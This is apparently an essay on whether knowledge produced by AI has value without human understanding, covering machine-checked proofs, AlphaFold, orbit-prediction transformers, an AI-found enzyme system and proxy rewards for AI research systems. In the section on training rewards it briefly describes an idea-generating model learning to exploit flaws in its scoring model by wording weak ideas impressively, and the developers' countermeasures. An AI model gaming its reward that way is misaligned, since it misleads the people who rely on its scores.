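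The other reason is that the proof has to help people understand the structures it is about, by showing why the theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson say that a proof no human mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. This goes too far, because they also accept that just knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others, and the Riemann hypothesis is perhaps the best example. But their argument does show that a proof can be correct and still lack most of what mathematicians wanted from it.

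Weatherall and Wolfson use fruitful mistakes to show that correctness is not necessary. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs*, published in 1895, founded the branch of mathematics that uses algebra to study shapes, but it was full of errors. Poincaré claimed that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it passes a test that, roughly speaking, counts its holes. He later found a space that passes the test but is not a sphere, and he asked whether a stricter test would work. This question became the Poincaré conjecture. Work on it and related problems earned four Fields Medals, one of which Grigori Perelman declined.

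The logician Gottlob Frege made an even more public mistake. Printing of the last volume of his attempt to derive mathematics from logic was almost finished when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction. David Hilbert, John von Neumann and Kurt Gödel joined the effort to understand what had gone wrong, which led to results about the limits of formal systems.

Poincaré's and Frege's mistakes were valuable for what they led to, so they show that a wrong argument can have great instrumental value, but not that mathematicians could ultimately do without correct ones. If nobody had noticed Poincaré's error, it would have led only to more errors. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof cannot by itself justify believing anything. They conclude that epistemic value belongs to the whole process of conjecturing, checking and correcting, not to the final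 text. If they are right, an unread proof has so far contributed very little to that process, even though it is correct and Frege's system was not.

They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that writes readable papers on questions mathematicians care about. They think something would still be missing, because the system would have chosen and proved its theorems for the wrong reasons. They call its text "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it.

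The part about reasons is doubtful. G. H. Hardy admitted that he took up mathematics because he "wanted to beat other boys", and his theorems are no worse for it. Weatherall and Wolfson could answer that Hardy still chose each step of a proof for mathematical reasons. But if a machine's paper gave its readers the same understanding as one of Hardy's, its origin would affect only who deserves the credit. Weatherall and Wolfson's claim that the good comes about when somebody reads the paper is more plausible.

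### Truth without a reader

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) replies to the Fields medallists. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He thinks that, to the extent mathematics is valuable for discovering truths that hold whether or not we can grasp them, people should welcome machines that find more.

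Nguyen compares proving theorems with finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but is now done by satellite. Nobody mourns the old methods. But sailors wanted to know their longitude so they could reach port, and satellites give them all they wanted. The comparison works for theorems only if people want nothing from a proof except the answer.

He also appeals to Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist independently of us. But this view does not support the claim that the value lies in the truth itself. If the Riemann hypothesis was true long before anyone stated it, Alpöge's proof did not add a truth to the world but allowed people to be sure of one that already existed. Klainerman also believes in a mathematical reality beyond the physical world and concludes that the mind's task is to explore it.

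Nguyen's best point is that human mathematics already exceeds what any one person can understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages written over decades. Klainerman reports that his and his colleagues' proof of the stability of black holes fills well over two thousand pages. If a theorem counts as understood only when one person grasps the whole proof, people did not fully understand some of their own theorems even before AI. However, a person worked out each part of these proofs and could explain it to a colleague, whereas the Riemann proof has many millions of lines that no person has thought through.

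M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. He finds it strange that mathematicians spent decades rewarding one another for output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them.

There is no obvious reason to assume this. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves imagine a system that proves new theorems and then writes textbooks, records lectures and answers students' questions about them. But even a perfect teacher might be unable to explain some theorems, because there is no computable limit on how long the shortest proof of a short statement can be. With such a limit, a computer could settle whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that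 no procedure can do this. Some short theorems must therefore have no proof short enough for a person to read. Nobody has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and a proof of 17 million lines may be only the first and clumsiest.

People would still need time to study the explanations. By DeMillo and Lipton's count, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October 2026. The number of mathematicians who can read them is not growing that fast.

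### Understanding that comes later

Another result of 2026 shows how understanding can come after certainty. Some rules for moving points use only polynomials, that is, sums and products of the coordinates and constants. One such rule sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another polynomial rule undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point, and for the first rule it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, says that whenever a polynomial rule's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes it.

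In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Anyone who knows some calculus can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. A reader could therefore know within minutes that the conjecture was false and still have no idea where the counterexample came from. As his title suggests, Tao was helping people absorb a result they were already certain of.

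Mathematicians have often understood a result long after proving it. Srivastava (2026) gives an example from algebra in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*. In 1962 William Leavitt constructed some algebras in which the usual idea of dimension breaks down, so that one copy of the algebra has the same structure as several copies put together. Mathematicians could already be sure that Leavitt was right, but it took them about forty years to recognise his algebras as the simplest members of a large family, in which each algebra's properties can be read from a diagram of points and arrows.

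The danger is that nobody will do the later work. Srivastava imagines that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover modularity, the body of ideas that made Andrew Wiles's proof important and now organises much of number theory. Wiles worked on the problem for years because it was famous and unsolved, and he might have chosen another if a machine had solved it first. DeMillo and Lipton report that Tao similarly worries that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones.

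Mathematicians can tell fairly easily whether they have understood a proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI in their work on fluid equations in August 2026, and Gamburd notes that Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Nobody can yet explain the main ideas of the Riemann proof in this way.

### Established, known or understood

Whether a proof that no person understands is good in itself depends on whether the value comes from establishing a truth, knowing it or understanding it.

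The smaller results inside the 17 million lines are a better test of whether it is good merely to establish a truth than the Riemann hypothesis, which everyone who follows the news now knows is true. Lean has checked all of these results, but no person has any of them in mind. Almost none of the arguments for final value apply to them, because Aristotle, Ross, Moore and Hurka were all concerned with what somebody knows, understands or enjoys. A defender could say that the file has final value as an object, as Kagan says of Lincoln's pen, but that is not the value of knowledge. The remaining reason to value these results is that somebody may use them one day, as William James said of the truths we store in reference books.

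If the good lies in knowing, the Riemann proof has already done some good. As with the Noperthedron, someone who relies on the computer's check knows the theorem, as long as she understands what it says. DeMillo and Lipton use an example from Euler to show why she must. He proved that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. This is true of the solids he had in mind, but the answer is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. A formal proof can go wrong in the same way if its definitions do not capture what people meant, and the checker will still accept it. The risk is fairly small for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts can write its statement in a few lines and check each definition.

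Hurka's account of knowledge applies fully here. Before November 2026, people who believed the hypothesis had 12 trillion favourable cases, but nothing ruled out an exception further along. Like the ticket holder in his lottery example, they were almost certainly right but did not know that the hypothesis was true, and now they do. Most of the other arguments give much less support to the value of merely knowing that the theorem is true. Moore held that knowledge has little or no value by itself, and someone who wondered why the hypothesis should be true still does not know. Wrenn could add that going from near certainty to certainty is a very small gain.

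If understanding is what has value in itself, these arguments become persuasive again. A proof that showed people why the hypothesis is true would add to the kind of understanding Ross valued, end the puzzlement Grimm described, and perhaps offer the beauty Moore cared about. But on this view the Riemann proof has so far added little final value, and most of the value it may add depends on what people learn from it.

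A person can understand a theorem without understanding its proof, however. A number theorist who knows why the zeros of Riemann's function determine how the primes are distributed can use the Riemann hypothesis to explain many facts about primes without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Physicists likewise used Newton's law of gravitation to explain the tides and the motions of the planets long before anyone could explain gravity. On Hurka's measure of relative generality, an unexplained theorem can be well worth knowing if it explains many other facts. A machine that produced opaque proofs of thousands of isolated theorems would add far less, because nobody could use those theorems to explain anything.

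### Whether the knower must be human

Many of the mathematicians in this debate assume that the understanding must be human. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who says that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". This is a reasonable goal for human mathematicians, but it does not follow that nobody else's understanding would have value. A parent can want her own child to learn to read without thinking it worthless for other children to do so.

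Srivastava says he need not settle whether a machine understands a proof, because he has to rebuild the understanding in his own mind either way. He is right about his own understanding, but if understanding is good in itself, it should be good wherever it occurs. Ross would presumably have judged the two universes the same way if their inhabitants had belonged to another species.

It is harder to say whether present AI systems know anything. A system that finds proofs does more than a reliable thermometer. Pagel describes agents that propose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims, compare progress and abandon dead ends, much as a research team does. That looks like responding to evidence, which Hurka requires of a knower. He also requires beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether such systems have any. Klainerman, a sceptic, argues that these systems learn only from finished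 texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them.

Even if the systems have beliefs, it is not clear which of them knows the theorem. About 10,000 agents shared the work on Navier–Stokes, and perhaps none of them ever held the whole argument. If knowledge has to be in somebody's mind, the agents may have known parts of the proof during the 88-hour run, and perhaps nobody knows any of it now, as when the author of an unread manuscript dies. Another AI system could come to know the proof by reading the file they left, as could a person with enough time.

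The arguments that knowledge has final value apply to AI systems to different degrees. A system that believed the Riemann hypothesis because of its proof would meet Hurka's conditions even if it felt nothing, but in that case Sidgwick and Moore would see hardly any value in its knowledge. Moore's highest goods also require the system to enjoy the proof's beauty. Ross's comparison is most persuasive when someone wanted the understanding, and it is doubtful that a system working on a conjecture because a company told it to wants to know the answer in the relevant sense.

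Counting AI systems as knowers also has an awkward consequence. Hurka wants to promote the total value of everyone's knowledge, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If each copy that read the proof counted as a separate knower, the easiest way to make the world better would be to have ever more copies read the same file. Few people would accept this, which suggests that most do not yet think of what these systems have as the kind of knowledge that is good in itself. One could avoid having to promote such copying by treating identical copies as one knower, or by denying that a knower without consciousness adds any value.

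## Prediction without explanation in the natural sciences

Mathematicians can now learn that a theorem is true from a proof that nobody follows. Natural scientists are in a similar position when a model correctly predicts what they will observe but gives them no theory they can understand. An accurate prediction is often enough for a doctor or an engineer. If it is enough for everyone, then understanding nature was only a means to predicting and controlling it, and people can do without that understanding once machines predict well.

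### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape can take months or years, so biologists spent half a century trying to predict shapes from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, did this about as accurately as experiments for many proteins. A free database now contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use these predictions to plan experiments, interpret unclear measurements and look for places where a drug could attach. The physicist Iulia Georgescu thinks the database is revolutionary partly because scientists from so many fields can use it (*Science Needs Scientists*).

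AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without providing a theory of how proteins fold. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, in The Transmitter, says it "replaces the step where understanding would have happened." AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured shapes and from comparisons between related proteins. For example, two amino acids that tend to change together across many species probably touch in the folded protein. Biologists already understood that clue, but nobody can follow how AlphaFold combines it with everything else it learned, which is stored in millions of numbers.

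The AlphaFold predictions that DeepMind published for human proteins in 2021 were confident for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. AlphaFold also usually gives a single shape for a protein that switches between several, and it does not describe how the chain folds.

Other sciences may find it hard to repeat this success. Channing and Ghosh (2025) point out in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that AlphaFold learned from millions of protein sequences, and that a regular contest, CASP, had given researchers a clearly defined problem and a standard way to score answers. A typical cancer study, by contrast, might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients.

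### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits are a cleaner test of what a predictive model has learned, because physicists know the law behind them. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions but did not explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained only to predict positions would also learn this force law.

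They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to predict each next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

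Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer had learned by giving it a few examples of a new task and studying its estimates for the rest. They trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its estimates of the other forces were poor. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the transformer's estimates. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples.

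| Sample | Formula for the force (m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r the distance) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

In three of the five formulas, the force does not depend on distance. A much simpler method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the law was not too hard to find from the data.

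The test seems fair, even though a planet's path does not reveal its mass. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same orbit around a much heavier sun, although the sun pulls harder on the heavy one. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two true forces from every solar system in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the transformer's predictions again fit a wrong law.

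A second experiment suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of the board game Othello, until nearly every move the models predicted was legal. When they further trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The original training had rewarded only predicting moves, so the model had often learned only as much about the board as that required. Models that had learned more about the board did better on new tasks that depended on it.

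Vafa and colleagues also tested three general chatbots from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one a planet's positions and ten of the forces, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in the models' training data. Current models are much stronger, so this small test is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

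### What a theory adds to a prediction

A short theory can apply to things beyond those used to develop it. An apple falling near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second every second. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the earth, so by Newton's law its acceleration towards the earth should be 60² = 3,600 times smaller, or about 0.0027 metres per second every second. The moon's orbit provides an independent check. The moon travels around a circle with a radius of 384,000 kilometres in 27.3 days, at about 1,020 metres per second. An object moving steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at its speed squared divided by the radius, which again gives 0.0027. Even a perfect table of the moon's positions would not show that the moon and the apple obey the same law.

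Predictions based only on past patterns can also fail when conditions change. Channing and Ghosh describe a model that predicts rainfall well because it has learned the seasonal cycles in its data, but stops working when the climate shifts.

People can also use a theory to predict what will happen if they intervene. The Transmitter gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who explained the electrical signal in a nerve as sodium rushing into the cell and potassium flowing out more slowly. Someone who knows this can work out that a poison that blocks the sodium, as pufferfish poison does, will stop the signal, which they couldn't work out from the signal's usual shape alone.

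AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, did badly on a test of this kind. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill took a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the protein's sequence so that the pocket lost most of the chemical groups that hold the ATP in place. AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems still predicted that ATP would bind in the pocket. Such predictions are not good enough for a drug designer who needs to know what a mutation will do.

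Theories help people find mistakes too. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's law predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed the law was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, which led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed, but no hidden planet explained it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for its path with a new theory of gravity. Both discrepancies were informative because Newton's law could not be adjusted to fit them, whereas a flexible model might have fitted each odd path as one more pattern.

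An essay in The Transmitter compares the transformer to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who placed the planets on circles that moved on other circles. His system gave good predictions for more than a thousand years, and the essay suggests that Newton's theory barely improved on them. The essay leaves out Kepler, whose ellipses had already made predictions much more accurate, but it is right that Newton's main contribution was a single law that covered planets, falling apples and tides.

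### Would a better predictor need a theory?

Someone who cares only about results can reply that a better machine could provide all these benefits even if nobody could read the theory inside it. AlphaFold already makes good predictions for proteins that nobody has measured, and it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. A model trained on enough experiments, including ones in which people intervened, might predict the effects of new interventions. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could identify the right shape for a protein from several candidates without its usual comparisons to related proteins. They took this as evidence that it had learned something about the physics of folding.

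*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this reply. It traces the orbit model's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring intervals were close together, and it learned this badly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. The model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

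To get from Kepler to Newton, they let the model see only the most recent positions. A planet's next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)².

A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve, but one that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. When limited to two positions, the model did develop an internal representation of Newton's force.

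Making the model larger helped much less. When Liu and colleagues gave the original kind of model more room to represent each position, it hardly learned the layout of space any better, and adding data helped less and less. These were small models, some trained on simple waves, so the results do not rule out that a far larger model would find the law unaided.

The three changes to the design were simple, but Liu and colleagues chose them knowing which law the model should find. When scientists don't know the law, they can't check a model against it. They can still test the model's predictions about interventions, as Masters and his colleagues did, and try designs until one passes.

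If they succeed, the benefits of a theory will no longer depend on anybody understanding it. The orbit experiment shows that a model that has found the underlying law is more useful than one that has only learned patterns, but the model could contain that law without anybody understanding it. So anyone who values understanding only as a means has to accept that people might one day need very little of it. For now they still need it, since scientists found AlphaFold 3's mistake by knowing how ATP binds.

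Georgescu resists this conclusion by appealing to the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. Georgescu infers that understanding will always require human investigators, even if machines make the discoveries and produce the explanations. But a commenter on the essay asked why another layer of AI tools could not apply the theories fruitfully. On de Regt's definition, the answer seems to depend on whether such tools count as scientists. Georgescu's conclusion holds if we want *people* to understand, which is a claim about our goals.

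### Wanting to understand anyway

An essay in The Transmitter defends understanding mainly because it generalises, which gives limited support to the claim that understanding is valuable in itself. The essay accepts that many people value understanding, and notes that the Medici family supported Galileo because they wanted a court philosopher, not better navigation tables. But it calls the "warm glow of understanding" a scientist's private reward. The US government spends about $200 million a year on the National Endowment for the Arts and more than $50 billion on the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The essay concludes that the beauty of understanding is not why the public pays for science, and that the public would probably be content with useful predictions alone.

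The budgets suggest that the public mostly wants results, but they are weak evidence of how much it values understanding, because most of the money goes to medical research. Better evidence comes from the French survey about particle accelerators, in which about half of the respondents said they would pay something.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, go further towards treating understanding as an aim of its own. Their paper draws on a workshop they held for astronomers, philosophers and others at Ohio State University in December 2025. They treat prediction, explanation, manipulation and understanding as separate goods, any of which can occur without some of the others. For example, an idealised model may predict badly and still help people grasp which causes matter.

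They also think that experiments on rediscovering Newton's laws rest on an outdated picture of astronomy. Astronomers already know the forces that shape galaxies, and their simulations reproduce telescope observations remarkably well. They still want to understand how particular galaxies came to look as they do, and how events on small and large scales affect each other. On this view, understanding requires more than the right law, so finding Newton's force would not give a model understanding. The paper describes understanding as something people must be able to communicate, so that others can rebuild it in their own minds.

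However, it also recommends "pragmatic understanding", the skill of using one's knowledge and tools to achieve scientific aims. This fits the history of computer simulations, which astronomers once dismissed as not real theory but now accept. They might come to accept opaque AI models in the same way. But this notion leaves open whether understanding is itself one of the aims or only the skill of achieving them.

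Astronomy itself is perhaps a better argument than anything in the paper that understanding matters for more than prediction and control. Nobody can control a galaxy, and hardly any practical decision depends on how one formed. Yet astronomers who can already simulate galaxies well still want to know why galaxies look as they do. Their training may have taught them to prize explanations, but people without that training also ask where the stars came from.

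### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a finding that so far offers neither an explanation nor a use. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked its model Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. The agents scored 3,564 candidates and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

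In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe an AI agent that noticed a repeating pattern "by eye" while reading the raw DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. The researchers explain that ordinary search programs miss unusual patterns like this one because they look only for features that someone has specified in advance.

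The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, a row of repeats holds the instructions for RNA guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Anthropic's laboratory found that the virus's repeats also produce distinct short RNAs. In one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic described the function as unknown when it last updated its announcement, on 28 October, and nobody seems to have reported one since.

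The finding may not have been new to everyone. A researcher at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the finding matched that work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Even if only use counts, the finding can be worth something, because it may change what biologists do next. Suppose that testing the short RNAs would cost $1 million and that a new gene-editing tool would be worth $200 million. If the tests have a 2% chance of leading to such a tool, they are worth running, and the finding is already worth 0.02 × $200 million − $1 million = $3 million. If the chance is 0.4%, the expected benefit is only $0.8 million, so the tests are not worth running for this purpose and the finding is worth nothing. Nobody knows the real chance. Bassi (2026) notes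 in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that it is unclear whether the system will have any use, while 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, thinks such repeats deserve closer study.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) cites past discoveries as grounds for optimism. Biologists found restriction enzymes in the defences of bacteria and later used them to cut and join genes. An enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of the standard method for copying DNA, and CRISPR first appeared as an unexplained repeat. Like Flexner's stories, these examples leave out the oddities that led nowhere. A search by AI agents leaves a complete list of what it found, so biologists could learn how often such oddities turn out to be useful by following up all 19 reports.

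If knowledge is good in itself, the finding has added little value so far. On Hurka's measure, an isolated fact about some viruses that explains nothing else is worth about as much as any other isolated fact. If the Copenhagen team already knew it, even that small gain is not entirely new. If only understanding is valuable, the finding has so far produced a good question, namely why a virus would carry these repeats and use so much of its RNA for them.

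A good question can lead to important discoveries. Georgescu describes how Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer in 1953 to simulate a chain of masses joined by springs. They expected the energy to spread evenly along the chain, but it kept returning to where it had started. They couldn't explain this and had no use for it. Work on the puzzle later led to the discovery of solitons, waves that travel without changing shape, and contributed to chaos theory.

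If experiments showed that the viral system could never be useful to people, for gene editing or anything else, someone who cares only about use would have no reason to keep studying it, but someone who values understanding would still want to know what it does for the virus.

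## What present AI research systems are rewarded for

What developers reward largely determines whether an AI system would keep studying something useless, as the viral enzyme system may prove to be. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such systems, a model produces several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers use the scores only to choose which results to show to scientists. Either way, they need a score that a computer can produce thousands of times. Nobody can compute how much a piece of knowledge is worth, so developers use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want.

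### Proofs and measured properties

Proof checkers such as Lean provide the most reliable score. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes large gains in mathematical reasoning and programming to rewards that a computer can verify, such as proof checks and automatic software tests.

A proof check tests only whether a proof is correct. Lean accepts a proof that 1,001 is odd just as it accepts the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis, and it does not favor a short proof that people can follow. A system rewarded only for passing this check learns to find proofs, and the people who choose its problems decide whether the theorems matter. The conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026 were famous because mathematicians had cared about them for decades.

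In the natural sciences, developers often aim at a property they can measure. *Introductory Notes* (Manyika, 2026) describes models that design proteins to bind to a chosen target, such as a site on a virus. The model starts with the amino acids in random positions and removes the randomness step by step until the protein's shape fits the site. Manyika, a senior executive at Google, reports that in laboratory tests these designs bind far more often than those from earlier methods.

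Binding tracks only part of a protein's instrumental value, since a protein that binds tightly may still be toxic. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give a similar example from battery research. The solid material that carries ions through a new kind of battery must conduct them well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. The MatterGen system can generate materials to fit whichever property its users specify, so they still have to judge which of these requirements is holding batteries back.

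Bisht and colleagues think that AI tools distort this judgment through the "McNamara fallacy", in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores the rest, assumes that the rest is unimportant, and finally denies that it exists. Fast feedback makes easy measures more tempting. A proof checker can respond within seconds, while a standard calculation of a material's stability takes hours and gives only an estimate. Making the material can take months.

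### What experts find interesting

Pure research often has no target property to measure, so some developers ask scientists what interests them. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) introduces SciMuse, a system that suggests joint projects for pairs of scientists. It uses a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, in which two concepts are linked if any of 58 million papers mentions them together. SciMuse finds concepts in the two scientists' recent papers, and a language model combines one concept from each scientist into a project.

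Gu and Krenn asked 267 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate such ideas, and 110 took part. They gave 4,451 ratings on a scale from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The average was 2.4 and the most common rating was 1, but 24.9% of the ideas received a 4 or 5. Doctoral students also wrote ideas for six of the leaders, with ten minutes for each idea and no internet. The leaders gave a 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' ideas, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of those from the newer GPT-5.2, and these differences are within the margin of error.

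Gu and Krenn also trained a small neural network to predict the ratings from the network of concepts. About half of its top five suggestions had received a 4 or 5, roughly twice the usual rate.

Gu and Krenn use "interest" to mean an early sign that an idea deserves more thought. An idea can be interesting but impractical, or important but obvious. Their score therefore measures something like the natural curiosity that Kitcher counted as a source of significance, but only that of successful specialists. The leaders gave lower ratings to projects with partners whose fields were far from their own. A system rewarded for high ratings from them could learn to suggest more of what they already do.

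In *TIGER* (November 2026), Gu, Lin and colleagues went further and turned ratings into a training reward. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 ideas. For each researcher, the team trained one model to predict the ratings and a second to propose ideas that the first would rate highly. The second model can learn to exploit flaws in the first, for example by wording weak ideas impressively. The team therefore had a third model rewrite every idea in neutral language before scoring, and a fourth subtract points for faults such as unsupported claims, lack of novelty or low significance. An idea has low significance if it would be worth little even if it succeeded. The fourth model makes that judgment, so a language model in effect decides the question that divides Hurka and Kitcher.

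Of the two researchers, one preferred TIGER's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17. Someone choosing at random would pick TIGER's ideas at least 17 times nearly 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the training led to ideas people prefer.

### Links and citations

Other developers try to predict what scientists will do. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) describes the Science4Cast competition, which used a network of concepts from 143,000 papers on AI. Competitors received the network as it stood in 2017 and had to predict which unlinked concepts would appear together in a paper by 2020 (*A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers*, 2022). A correct prediction shows which concepts scientists combined, but not whether combining them was worthwhile.

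Two systems from 2026 are trained using citations, which at least indicate that other scientists noticed a result. Tong and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in a pair had more citations. The most accurate version was right for 82.7% of test pairs. They then trained another model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas to existing papers. It produces a group of ideas, Scientific Judge compares each idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

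Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted papers into five classes by citations per year and trained a model to predict the class from a paper's goal and idea. A generated idea earns a reward of 0 if the model predicts almost no citations, 2.5 if it predicts between 5 and 15 a year, and 5 if it predicts 40 or more. The model picked the right class 48% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Kale and colleagues admit that citations are an imperfect signal, but argue that the usual alternatives, such as novelty and clarity, are easy to judge immediately but are weak evidence of whether anyone will later use the idea.

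Citations are the closest of these proxies to Hurka's relative generality and to Alvin Weinberg's test of whether a field illuminates its neighbours, because scientists often cite the work they build on. But scientists also cite papers to criticise them, and they can overlook good work for decades. Mendel's experiments, for example, would at first have scored almost nothing on Kale and colleagues' scale.

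Interest and citations can also conflict. In Gu and Krenn's study, group leaders tended to give lower ratings to ideas built on highly cited concepts, perhaps because they found popular subjects less surprising. A developer who rewards a system for either interest or citations may therefore get less of the other.

### Models that judge other models

Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses for a goal that a scientist sets, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) explains that the agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through debates of several rounds, mostly matches similar hypotheses, and gives priority to new and highly ranked ones. Scientists can add their own reviews. The ranking depends on AI models' judgments of which hypotheses are more convincing, so its value depends on how good those judgments are.

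Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* describes a trial in which biologists at Imperial College London asked the system how certain genes move between bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. But one success on a question that people chose is limited evidence of how well the system would rank questions.

Other studies have compared the judgments of models and people. Gu and Krenn had GPT-4o rank SciMuse's ideas through thousands of pairwise comparisons. About 46% of its top five had received a 4 or 5 from the group leaders, so the ranking carried some information about human interest. TIGER's developers found much less agreement in some cases. They had three AI models rate the same 2,000 ideas as the two doctoral researchers, and trained a predictor on each rater's scores. The table gives the share of pairs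 of ideas that each predictor put in the same order as the human researcher did.

| Whose ratings the predictor learned from | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 77% | 80% |
| The other human researcher's | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra's | 67% | 62% |
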